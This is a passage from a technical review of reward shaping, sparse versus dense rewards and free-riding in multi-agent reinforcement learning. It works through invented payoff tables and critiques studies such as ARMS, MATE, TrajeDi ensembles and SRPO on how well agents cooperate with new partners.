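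The dense-trained agents scored 2 to 6 per cent lower than the sparse-trained agents in all nine comparisons. In Balance, CERMIC agents scored 67.3 after sparse training and 65.6 after dense training. The table's caption mistakenly describes the drop as running from dense-trained to sparse-trained agents, but the numbers and the main text both show the reverse.

This comparison tests which training reward produces better behaviour on one common scale. A trained agent in this system chooses actions from what it observes and does not use the reward, so if it has stopped learning, changing the reward at test time changes only how the researchers score its behaviour. Pan and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of how well agents generalise to a sparse-reward setting, although that phrase suggests that the agents faced a harder environment.

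It is not entirely clear whether that scale was sparse or dense. The main text says that testing used sparse reward, but an appendix says that the final scores used the original dense rewards. The sparse-trained scores are also identical to those in the paper's main results. If the scale was sparse, a small disadvantage for dense-trained agents would be unsurprising, because they had trained for a slightly different objective. If it was dense, they did worse on the reward they had trained with, which would be stronger evidence for sparse training.

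For two of the three methods, "sparse" describes only the reward from the environment. CERMIC adds a curiosity reward at every step and ICES adds rewards for exploration, so agents trained with either could receive frequent rewards even when the task reward was rare. The third method, CPM, is not curiosity-driven, but it also scored 4 to 6 per cent higher after sparse training.

Pan and colleagues give no seed counts or error ranges for this comparison. They also did not test the agents with new partners, which is a pity because the two groups are already close in skill.

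### Does sparse reward leave more strategies open?

The main argument for sparse reward is that it specifies a result without prescribing a method. A delivery earns 20 points whichever pot the cooks use and however they divide the work. Shaping can favour one method over another. If only the cook who puts an onion in the pot earns the 3 points, a cook who passes onions across the counter earns none of them, even when passing is faster. Training on deliveries alone does not discourage passing in this way.

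Sparse-trained agents are not necessarily more flexible, because they may learn only one of the many strategies that the reward allows. In the lever game, the reward is the same for all ten levers, yet each pair learns to use only one. Suppose the designers added 0.1 points during training whenever both players chose lever 3. Pairs that learned well would all choose lever 3, and their cross-play score on the original reward would rise from 0.1 to 1.0. Prescribing a lever would make agents from different runs compatible, but they would still fail to coordinate with a partner whose designers had favoured lever 7.

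When a reward allows several stable solutions, the starting policies and the learning algorithm can determine which one the players reach. Shcherbinin and colleagues show this in Stag Hunt, a game where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each play safe by hunting alone. Ordinary learning led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of a grid of 441 starting policies. With the same rewards, a learning rule that also took account of how each player's behaviour affected the other's learning led to cooperation from 42.6 per cent.

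Sparse reward may be more useful for producing training partners. If separate runs find different ways to do the task, an agent that trains with all the resulting partners has to cope with more than one. This would help only if enough runs learned the task and the differences between them required different responses. Neither *CooT* nor Pan and colleagues tested this idea. *CooT* probably used ready-made partners for both rewards, and Pan and colleagues tested no unfamiliar partners. A direct test would create one pool of partners with sparse reward and another with shaped reward, match the pools for skill, and train a new agent on each with the same reward. Any difference in how the two new agents then performed with the same outside partners would come from the pools.

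## Adding intermediate rewards

Intermediate rewards make learning easier, but they also change the agents' payoffs. A large enough reward for one step can lead agents to neglect the rest of the task. Even a game with a single decision can show this.

### The pot-and-dish game

Suppose two cooks, A and B, each choose either to fill the pot or to fetch a dish and serve. They deliver a soup and earn 20 points each if they choose different jobs, and earn nothing if they choose the same one. They can therefore settle on either of two conventions, one where A fills and B serves, and one where they swap.

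Now the designer adds 9 points for filling the pot (3 for each onion) and 3 points for fetching the dish. Each reward goes only to the cook who does that job. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, and includes a version where filling the pot earns 30 points. All the numbers are invented.

| Choices | Task reward only | Filling +9, serving +3 | Filling +30, serving +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fills, B serves | 20, 20 | 29, 23 | 50, 23 |
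| A serves, B fills | 20, 20 | 23, 29 | 23, 50 |
| Both fill | 0, 0 | 9, 9 | 30, 30 |
| Both serve | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

With 9 points for filling, both conventions are still Nash equilibria, meaning that neither cook can gain by changing its own choice alone. The cook who serves would drop from 23 to 9 by switching, and the cook who fills would drop from 29 to 3. But each cook now earns more in the convention where it fills.

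The extra points also affect how the cooks learn. If a cook's partner still chooses at random, filling earns an average of 19 points and serving earns 13, whereas both would earn 10 without shaping. Both cooks therefore tend to favour filling at first. Serving becomes the better choice only when the partner fills more than 65 per cent of the time, so one cook eventually has to switch to serving. Which one switches may depend on small differences in their starting policies, and separate training runs can easily end in different conventions.

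When the reward for filling the pot is 30 points, a cook earns more by filling than by serving, whatever its partner does. If the partner serves, filling earns 50 points instead of 3, and if the partner fills, it earns 30 instead of 23. Both cooks therefore fill the pot, and nobody serves the soup. This happens whenever the reward for filling exceeds 23 points, which is what the server earns from the delivery and the dish together.

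Giving both cooks every intermediate reward would end the conflict over roles, since each would earn 32 points in either convention of the 9-point game, but it would not move the threshold. In the 30-point game, each cook would earn more if both filled (60 points) than if they split the jobs (53 points).

### Rewards that cancel out

Agents can also collect the same intermediate reward repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress and learned to ride in circles instead of reaching its goal. A kitchen task that gave 3 points each time a cook picked up a dish would have the same flaw if the cook could put the dish down and pick it up again.

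Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking points back when progress is undone. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an additional reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its other rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additional rewards contribute

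$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first two terms of the sum, $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, show why: $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancels when they are added. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot affect.

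Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 3 points for each onion in the pot. A cook earns 9 points for loading three onions and loses them when the soup leaves the pot, or when the episode ends if the soup is never served. The same rule would restore the original payoffs of 20 and 0 in the pot-and-dish game, even if a full pot had a potential of 30. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, two cooks who both went to the pot could keep the points, and filling the pot could again earn more than serving.

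With discounting, potential-based rewards can also be very frequent. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if a full pot has a potential of 9, the agent loses 0.09 points at every step until the soup leaves the pot. These small losses and the final deduction exactly offset the points for filling. A designer can therefore make rewards much more frequent without changing which policies are best, which a fixed number of points per onion does not guarantee.

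### The same equilibria, but perhaps a different convention

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents. The proof considers one agent at a time and holds the other agents' policies fixed. Shaping then changes the return of each of the agent's policies by the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so its best responses stay the same. This is true of every agent, so the equilibria are the same no matter how many agents receive shaping.

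This rules out the failure in the 30-point game, where shaping destroyed both conventions. But agents may still learn a different convention than they would without shaping. A game can have several equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in experiments that shaping can change which one the agents reach, because it changes what they try while learning.

Their second result helps explain how. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Potential-based shaping has the same effect on behaviour as raising the initial estimates for each state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimates. Suppose the estimates for the full-pot state start at 9. The agent updates its estimate for adding the last onion partly from those for the full-pot state, so adding the onion soon seems worthwhile, even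 if the agent has never delivered a soup.

An agent learning alone would eventually correct misleading starting estimates, given enough experience and the usual conditions for Q-learning. When two agents learn together, each adapts to the other while its partner's estimates are still wrong. If one cook begins by filling the pot often, the other learns to serve, and once both settle into these roles, neither has a reason to change.

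Shaping could make policies more or less robust to new partners. Suppose one cook always starts on the left of the kitchen and the other on the right, and a pair scores 20 if their conventions match and 0 if they don't. Without shaping, half of all training runs settle on the left cook filling the pot, so agents from different runs match half the time and average 10 points in cross-play. A potential that is higher when the left cook holds an onion might lead nine runs in ten to settle on the left cook filling. Two such runs would match with probability 0.82 ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), which raises the cross-play score to 16.4. But if the partners came from a designer who had favoured the right cook equally strongly, the probability of a match would be 0.18 and the score 3.6. In all these cases, self-play scores would be 20 and both conventions would be equilibria.

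Designers use shaping to assign roles. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tests this in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, with rewards that encourage players to take on specific roles or keep a minimum distance from their teammates. Potential-based shaping preserves all of a game's equilibria, including the bad ones. If both cooks in the pot-and-dish game choose at random, neither can improve on its average of 10 points unless the other also changes, and shaping doesn't alter that.

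*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the proof to potentials that change during training. For the additions to cancel, the points an agent gains on entering a state and the points it loses on leaving must both use the state's potential at the time the agent arrived. The extension also covers random potentials that never settle.

This condition is easy to break in practice. Many systems reuse stored experience, and Bahrpeyma warns that combining an old potential for one state with an updated potential for the next breaks the cancellation. The proofs also establish little about how quickly neural networks learn or what they learn in a limited time. For example, adding the same constant to every potential should not change the best policy, but Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study in which it measurably improved learning.

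### Annealing

Most work on Overcooked uses ordinary intermediate rewards and phases them out. Yang and colleagues give the formula for their burrito kitchen, where agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_i^t = r_{\text{sparse}}^t + \eta_t\, r_{\text{dense},i}^t.$$

The first term is the shared reward for deliveries. The second rewards the agent for its own intermediate steps, such as cooking ingredients, washing dishes and dealing with hazards. The weight $\eta_t$ falls towards zero during training, so "dense-trained" describes only part of such an agent's training.

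Annealing would eventually restore the conventions in the 30-point game. With weight $\eta$, a cook whose partner fills earns $20 + 3\eta$ by serving and $30\eta$ by filling, so serving is better once $\eta$ drops below about 0.74. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, filling is the better choice for both cooks during roughly the first quarter of training. After that, a cook can gain by serving, but it must try serving to find this out. An agent that has almost stopped exploring by then may keep filling the pot for a long time.

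In the 9-point game, annealing the shaping reward removes the preference for filling but gives the cooks no reason to change roles. Both conventions are equilibria at every shaping weight from 1 to 0, so a team that settles on one early can keep it after the shaping ends. Early shaping could therefore be one source of the rigid habits that Carroll and colleagues saw.

Annealing can also be combined with potential-based shaping. If the shaping weight changes only between episodes, the shaping rewards still cancel within each episode. The equilibria then stay the same throughout training, although early shaping can influence which one the agents reach.

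### Keeping assistance rewards separate

Another approach is to learn from intermediate rewards without adding them to the task reward. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) proposes Multi-agent Task Ensemble (MATE), which gives each agent several policies. One policy learns from the task reward, and each of the others learns from a different assistance reward. A controller, trained only on the task reward, chooses which policy acts at each step. Every policy also learns from the experience the others collect.

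For instance, a cook could have one policy rewarded for filling pots and another rewarded for deliveries. The pot-filling policy might help the team produce its first soups, which both policies could then learn from. If it later filled pots that nobody emptied, the controller could stop choosing it.

One test of MATE used a small StarCraft battle in which three marines fight scripted opponents. The task reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. An assistance reward for damage was more frequent but gave the marines no reason to protect themselves. Agents that pursued it won about half the time, and adding the two rewards gave similar results. Agents trained on wins alone did not learn a good policy. MATE won nearly every battle, as did IRAT, an earlier method that also trains separate policies for the two rewards.

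Another comparison switched from the damage reward to the task reward midway through training, which the researchers say can destabilise learning. This resembles annealing in one abrupt step, so the result may not apply to a gradual decline. The agents that received both rewards together kept the damage reward throughout training, so these experiments don't test whether MATE outperforms ordinary annealing.

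Yang, Meyer and de Nijs also show that MATE converges to the best policy when it uses a suitable algorithm such as tabular Q-learning. "Without bias" refers to this objective. The assistance policies still affect the team's early experience, so they could affect which convention it learns. The marines fought only beside teammates they had trained with, so the experiment provides no evidence about new partners.

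### Learning a dense reward from a sparse one

Designers can also let a program work out the intermediate rewards. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, train a neural network to produce a reward at every step, using only the sparse reward as a guide. Training alternates between two phases. First, the agents learn from the current version of the dense reward, which replaces the original reward completely. Next, the system takes pairs of 16-step segments from their recent experience and adjusts the reward network so that the segment with more sparse reward also gets a higher total from the network. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is that total for a segment $\tau$, the network's probability that segment $\tau_1$ is better than $\tau_2$ is

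$$P(\tau_1 \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}.$$

If two reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same order and nothing is random, an agent's best responses to fixed partners are the same under both. If this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria are also the same. The method relies on this result, but in practice the network learns from a sample of short segments and can only approximate the correct ranking.

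The assumption about chance is especially important for work with unfamiliar partners. Suppose a cook can make a soup alone for 20 points or start a joint plan that earns 30 if its partner helps and nothing otherwise. If the partner helps half the time, the joint plan averages 15 points, so working alone is better. A learned reward of 0, 1 and 30 for the same outcomes would keep their ranking, but working alone would earn only 1 point while the joint plan would still average 15. A learned reward with the right ranking could therefore lead an agent to rely too heavily on its partner. The proof assumes that other agents are predictable once their policies are fixed, although the paper's definition of a policy allows random choices.

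Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, where 8, 16 or 32 agents repeatedly travelled to new destinations without blocking one another. Each agent could see a planned route and earned 0.01 points whenever it stepped onto a location along it. To make the reward sparser, the researchers kept the same rewarded events but gave agents their accumulated points only every 10, 20 or 30 steps.

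The table shows the total of the original route points that 16 agents earned on the training map, with the standard deviation. "Potential-based" shaping used the distance to the destination in grid steps, ignoring obstacles.

| Steps between rewards | No shaping | Potential-based | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 ± 245 | 1,601 ± 78 | 2,249 ± 48 |
| 20 | 1,213 ± 79 | 1,307 ± 83 | 2,156 ± 28 |
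| 30 | 763 ± 201 | 905 ± 72 | 1,800 ± 70 |

When the interval between rewards rose from 10 steps to 30, agents without shaping earned 53 per cent less, while ARMS agents earned only 20 per cent less. ARMS had no advantage when agents received their points immediately. The results without shaping are unusually direct evidence that rarer and later rewards slow learning, because the rewarded events and the size of each contribution stayed the same.

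But the high scores do not show that the agents were doing their job. These experiments used a low exploration setting, and when rewards came every 20 steps, the 16 ARMS agents together reached 0.002 destinations per step, or about one every two episodes. Many agents had learned to step back and forth over the same part of their route, collecting points about half the time.

Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, agents often block one another and repeat a few movements. The reward network then trains on little else, so it cannot learn that other behaviour would be better, and its rewards reinforce those movements. Raising the exploration setting about fifteenfold increased the 16-agent team's rate to 0.031, or roughly eight destinations per episode. With 32 agents, the rate rose from 0.010 to 0.118. With eight agents and the other learning algorithm tested,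 it rose only from 0.003 to 0.005.

Part of the problem was that the original reward gave credit for steps along the route even if the agent never arrived. A perfect copy of that reward's ranking would have had the same flaw. The paper reports these arrival rates only for ARMS, so they do not show whether agents trained without shaping reached more destinations.

With more exploration, ARMS agents also did well on 50 maps they had never seen. In teams of 32, they had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 for agents without shaping and 6.6 with potential-based shaping. But every agent on these maps used the same policy, so a shared convention about which way to swerve would have worked on all of them. The study tested generalisation to new maps but not to new partners.

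### Training with many different shapings

Powell and colleagues did test new partners, and they treated the choice of intermediate rewards as a source of useful variety. Three of their six features reward events: placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup. The others reward an agent for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or the soup. A shaping gives each feature a weight $w_k$, and the agent's total reward is

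$$R = r_{\text{sparse}} + \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$ at that step.

For each shaping, the researchers trained a population with a method called Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi). It trains several agents to do the task in different ways, along with one more agent that learns to work with all of them. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ are the varied agents and $BR$ is the additional one, training maximises

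$$J(BR) + \alpha\,\text{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J_{XP}(BR,\pi_i)+J(\pi_i)\big].$$

Here $J$ is a self-play score and $J_{XP}$ is the score of a mixed pair. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the varied agents differ in behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Ten shapings produce ten of these best-response agents, which vote as an ensemble on every action.

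The researchers compared four ways of choosing the ten shapings. The simplest draws the weights at random. Stratified sampling divides each weight's range into ten equal bands and uses each band once, to cover the whole range. The other two methods use the results of 41 earlier shapings. One prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to propose ten varied and effective shapings. The other trains a small neural network to predict scores and picks the best of 1,000 random candidates.

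The test partners had learned by an ordinary method, with no special preparation for new teammates, and each had its own randomly chosen reward shaping. The table gives the average task reward with these partners in three kitchens. The cooks share one area in Random3, while the other two kitchens force or strongly encourage cooperation.

| Training | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
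| Single agent, one fixed shaping | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ensemble, same fixed shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ensemble, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble, language-model shapings | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble, neural-network shapings | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ensemble, stratified shapings | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

Ensembling alone raised the score in Random3 from 20.6 to 67.4, and stratified shapings added another 64.0 points. Relative to the single agent's score, the gains from ensembling were 227, 141 and 59 per cent in the three kitchens. The paper describes the improvement as generally 40 to 70 per cent, which is close to how far the single agent falls below the ensemble as a percentage of the ensemble's score.

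Voting probably helps because it filters out individual mistakes. If ten agents each made the same mistake 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, six or more would make it together only about 5 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the same shaping are likely to share many of their mistakes, so varied shapings may make the vote more useful. Voting could also cause problems if half the agents followed one convention and half another. It also takes more compute, since it requires ten populations instead of one.

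Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which gives partners private rewards, scored 26.8 in Random3. Powell and colleagues report that this is far below their ensembles' scores, but it appears to be the score of a single agent. If so, it is fairer to compare it with the single TrajeDi agent's 20.6.

It is less clear that variety explains the rest of the improvement. The neural network's chosen shapings covered only 63 per cent of the available range, compared with 92 per cent for random shapings, yet the network's shapings scored higher in every kitchen. They also gave average weights above 9 to all three event rewards, so some of the benefit may have come from stronger or better-chosen rewards. Training an ensemble ten times on one of the network's best shapings would help separate the two explanations.

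Intermediate rewards can also be a poor guide to the final result, so selecting agents by them can favor worse ones. In Random0_Medium, agents trained on the language model's shapings had the highest shaped reward of the four varied ensembles (146.1) but the lowest task reward, which comes from deliveries (47.1).

The partners' rewards also came from the same family as the training rewards, with weights between 0 and 10 on the same six features. An agent could do well with all of these partners and still struggle with one rewarded for something else, such as passing ingredients across a counter.

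Every ensemble in the experiment trained with intermediate rewards. The results therefore support varying the shaping once a designer has decided to use it, but they cannot show whether shaped agents cope better with new partners than agents trained only on delivery rewards. The HSP and MEP comparison in *CooT* suggests that agents without shaping would score lower in many kitchens, but it used different partners and no ensembles. A direct test would add an ensemble of ten TrajeDi populations trained only on delivery rewards and pair it with the same partners as the existing ensembles.

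## Shared rewards and agents that leave the work to others

When agents share a reward but each bears the burden of its own work, an agent can benefit from free-riding. Training can then produce pairs in which one agent works and the other idles, and these pairs may score well until their agents are matched with new partners.

### A free-riding equilibrium

In an invented example, two agents each earn 1 point if a task succeeds. The chance of success is 0.9 if both work, 0.8 if only one works and 0.1 if neither does. An agent that works loses 0.15 points.

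| Choices | Chance of success | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A works, B shirks | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| A shirks, B works | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Neither works | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An agent does better to shirk if its partner works, earning 0.80 instead of 0.75. It does better to work if its partner shirks, earning 0.65 instead of 0.10. One agent working while the other shirks is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and either agent can end up as the worker. The problem is hard to see in the self-play score, because the pair earns 1.45 points in total and two workers would earn only 1.50.

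The problem appears in cross-play, where agents from separate runs are paired. If each agent is equally likely to be a worker or a shirker, a quarter of the pairs consist of two shirkers, who earn 0.10 each. The average chance of success falls only from 0.80 to 0.65, because half the pairs do as well as before and a quarter do better. A designer who looks only at the average could miss the pairs that almost always fail.

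### How reward frequency could matter

The cost of working lowers an agent's return in every episode, but the benefit is harder to detect. Beside a working partner, effort raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. If the reward comes once, at the end, each episode provides a single success or failure to learn from. After $n$ episodes of working and $n$ of shirking, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

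$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The 0.1 difference reaches twice its standard error at about 100 episodes of each option.

If working subtracts 0.15 from the agent's reward, better information would not make the agent work, because shirking earns it more when its partner works. If working subtracts only 0.05, it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Beside a working partner, however, the net gain is just 0.05, and detecting it takes about 400 episodes of each option. An agent could drift into shirking before it detects the gain. Its partner would then learn within a few episodes to do all the work, because working alone raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.8.

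More frequent rewards could prevent this mistake. If the task consisted of ten independent parts, each worth 0.1 points and with the same chances of success, the expected returns would stay the same, but 40 episodes would be enough instead of 400. However, if working carried a penalty of 0.15, this change would only help the agent learn sooner that shirking earns a higher return.

This argument uses invented numbers and leaves out a good deal. A few hundred episodes is not many when training lasts thousands, but the agents have to learn the value of many actions at once while their partners keep changing. A direct test could repeat the lottery comparison, penalize each agent for its own effort, and measure how much of the work each one does. The experiments below provide indirect evidence.

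### Planning for a partner who may stop working

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games with the same structure as the example. Each agent $i$ receives a shared reward $R$ minus a private cost $c_i$ for its own action:

$$u_i = R(a_1,\dots,a_N) - c_i(a_i).$$

Their remedy is to train agents to be cautious about what their partners might do. An ordinary agent maximises its average return with its actual partner. A strategically risk-averse agent instead maximises

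$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i}) = \min_p\Big[U_i(x_i,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Big],$$

where $x_i$ is its own policy, $x_{-i}$ is its partner's and $U_i$ is its ordinary expected return. The policy $p$ belongs to an imaginary partner that tries to do as much damage as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far this imaginary partner departs from the real one, and acts as a penalty for large departures. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the imaginary partner behaves like the real one. As $\tau$ grows, it approaches the worst partner possible.

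In the example with a cost of 0.15, suppose the partner works in 99 per cent of episodes. An ordinary agent values shirking at 0.793 and working at 0.749, so it shirks. With $\tau = 10$, the value of shirking falls to about 0.55 while working stays near 0.75. The agent now works because of the small chance that the partner stops, which would leave nobody working if the agent shirked.

Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion can make free-riding arbitrarily small in symmetric two-player games. They measure free-riding by the difference between the two players' expected costs. For each game there is a constant $C$ such that if risk aversion $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, this difference is at most $\delta$ at equilibrium. Halving the permitted difference requires four times as much risk aversion. The proof assumes that players choose somewhat randomly, so every action has some chance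 of occurring. Very risk-averse players care mainly about the worst partner they could have. In a symmetric game both players face the same worst case, which pushes them towards the same strategy. The printed proof appears to drop a factor in its last steps, but correcting this would change only the size of $C$.

The theorem guarantees that agents put in similar effort, but that effort can be low, since two agents that both do nothing have equal costs. Suppose the task succeeds with probability 0.9 if both agents work and 0.1 otherwise, and working again has a cost of 0.15. With a partner that works 99 per cent of the time, an agent prefers to work until $\tau$ reaches about 31. Beyond that, it prefers to idle because the risk of working for nothing outweighs the likely success. Strong risk aversion could therefore do harm in kitchens like Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other.

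Another of the paper's theorems shows that greater risk aversion always raises the expected shared reward in games where that reward depends on the sum of everyone's effort. For example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalized for the force it uses. By the formula in the paper's appendix, with the randomness parameter set to 1, each robot supplies a third of the required force when $\tau = 0$ and two fifths when $\tau = 1$. Each robot's payoff also rises, although at still higher values of $\tau$ the penalty for pushing outweighs the gain.

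### SRPO and its results

Finding the worst imaginary partner at every training step would take too much computation, so Qu and colleagues train one. Their algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives each agent an adversary that plays the partner's part during training. The adversary learns to lower the agent's return but is penalized for departing from the real partner's current policy. The penalty is meant to keep training stable and to stop agents from preparing only for unrealistically hostile partners.

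The comparison method is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent limits the size of its policy updates and treats its partners as part of the environment. Both methods had the same number of environment interactions. The experiments did not include methods that train agents with a varied pool of partners, such as Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

The main test used a simplified kitchen on a five-by-five grid. Both cooks earned 1 point whenever either picked up an onion and 10 points whenever either put one in the pot. Each cook lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 points for a collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested the agents in cross-play.

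IPPO always produced a pair in which one cook avoided moving and collected rewards from the other's work. Two idle cooks from different runs scored badly together, which gave the grid of cross-play scores a checkerboard pattern. SRPO agents with $\tau = 10$ shared the work and scored higher with their training partners, and their scores barely dropped with new partners. When the researchers raised $\tau$ gradually from zero, the idling disappeared once it passed a threshold. Making the agents' choices more random, a simpler remedy that had worked in the card game Hanabi, did not solve the problem.

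This is direct evidence that changing the training objective can reduce free-riding, and that agents can free-ride even when they receive rewards for intermediate steps. It does not show how reward frequency affects free-riding, because both methods used the same rewards.

The risk of collisions, as well as the private penalty for moving, may explain why one cook idles. A cook loses 1.6 points on a trip of eight moves and earns 11, so a second worker should gain more than it loses unless the cooks get in each other's way. But one collision carries the same penalty as ten moves. Early in training, when both cooks move erratically, standing still may be the safest choice, and a cook could keep the habit after its partner has become competent. A researcher could test this by training a new cook beside the hard-working one and seeing whether it also idles.

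In Tag, a pursuit game, two chasers share a reward of 1 point when either touches a runner. Qu and colleagues describe no private costs for the chasers, so their measure of free-riding would be zero no matter how unequally the chasers split the work. They infer free-riding-like behaviour from the pattern of scores, but incompatible conventions about who blocks and who chases could produce the same pattern. IPPO agents did much worse with new partners and with an unfamiliar runner. SRPO agents scored slightly lower in training but held up better in both tests, including when their partners were free-riding IPPO agents.

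Qu and colleagues also used a reduced version of Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. SRPO's scores again fell less with new partners. For a four-player game, they used one shared policy and a single adversary, which replaced a randomly chosen player in each round of training.

The last test applied SRPO to language models. Two models answered a school mathematics problem separately, then twice read both answers and revised their own. The researchers trained four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and paired models of different sizes. They counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were correct. SRPO was more accurate than IPPO in all six pairings, by 3 to 19 per cent in relative terms. In the pairing with the largest gain, accuracy was 0.711 with IPPO and 0.848 with SRPO. Models trained with SRPO also did better when paired with a small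 Llama model that had not been trained for the task.

| Trained model | Accuracy beside the Llama model, IPPO | Accuracy beside the Llama model, SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.378 | 0.405 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.552 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.901 | 0.917 |

The tables give no error ranges, and some of the gains are small. They also do not show whether both models did their share of the reasoning, since accuracy can be robust without shared effort. The smallest SRPO model answered only 40.5 per cent of problems correctly when paired with the Llama model, but when it was paired with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, both gave the right answer 87.3 per cent of the time. The small model therefore probably often adopted its partner's answer. The paper does not specify the training reward for this task or for Hanabi.

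An agent that keeps working whatever its partner does also lets the partner benefit from shirking. In the original example, a partner that stops working gains 0.05 points and the agent loses 0.10. With SRPO, the agent loses less than it would if it also shirked, but the partner still benefits.

### Larger teams and weaker signals

Adding teammates can make shared rewards more frequent but less useful for learning. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, using an environment with a switch and a collection point. Visiting the switch earns nothing but lets the next visitor to the collection point earn a reward. Teammates split all their rewards equally.

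An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for visiting the switch, but in a team with shared rewards it may get one because a teammate is at the collection point. Suppose each teammate is collecting a reward a quarter of the time, independently of the others. An agent at the switch then receives a reward 25 per cent of the time in a team of two, 58 per cent in a team of four and 99 per cent in a team of 16. Radke and colleagues prove that there are environments where this chance rises with team size. Shared rewards can therefore make it easier to learn actions that enable rewards but would otherwise earn nothing, such as the laser-blocking that Molinghen and Lenaerts studied.

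But the agent in the team of 16 almost always receives some reward, whatever it does. Its own action affects only a sixteenth of the team's average reward, and the rest depends on the other 15 agents. If their rewards vary independently, the number of observations needed to detect one agent's contribution grows roughly in proportion to the number of teammates, so a team of 16 would need about 15 times as many as a pair. Radke and colleagues make a related argument using information theory, proving that the information in the team reward shrinks towards zero as the team grows.

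In most of their experiments, small teams learned best. In a version of the switch environment with two extra, useless locations, a single agent achieved 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 66.5 per cent. Larger teams spent too much time at the switch and too little collecting, and learned to expect similar returns from every action.

In Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned the river, but two of them worked on the same stretch and added few apples. In Neural MMO, agents must gather both food and water. The best teams there had two to four members, and a lone agent earned nothing.

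These results support the idea that reward frequency is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn about its own work. They do not isolate the effect, because larger teams also have more agents to do the work, and those agents can get in each other's way. In Cleanup, a larger team also shares the same map's apples among more agents, which lowers the average reward even if everyone behaves sensibly. The experiments measured learning within a team and did not test agents with new partners.

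### Help that nobody sees

Agents may also fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards designed a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door. If both doors open within 150 steps, each agent earns another point. To earn that extra point, the agent that finds the key first has to drop it after opening its door so that the other can use it.

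Each agent sees only the squares around it, so it cannot tell whether its partner has held the key and left it behind. The researchers call leaving the key a hidden gift. The agent that drops the key gets no immediate reward, and gets one later only if its partner finds the key and has learned to use it, which seldom happens early in training.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, running each ten times. All of them ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. Several stopped dropping the key altogether. Others learned to open their own doors but rarely passed the key on. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

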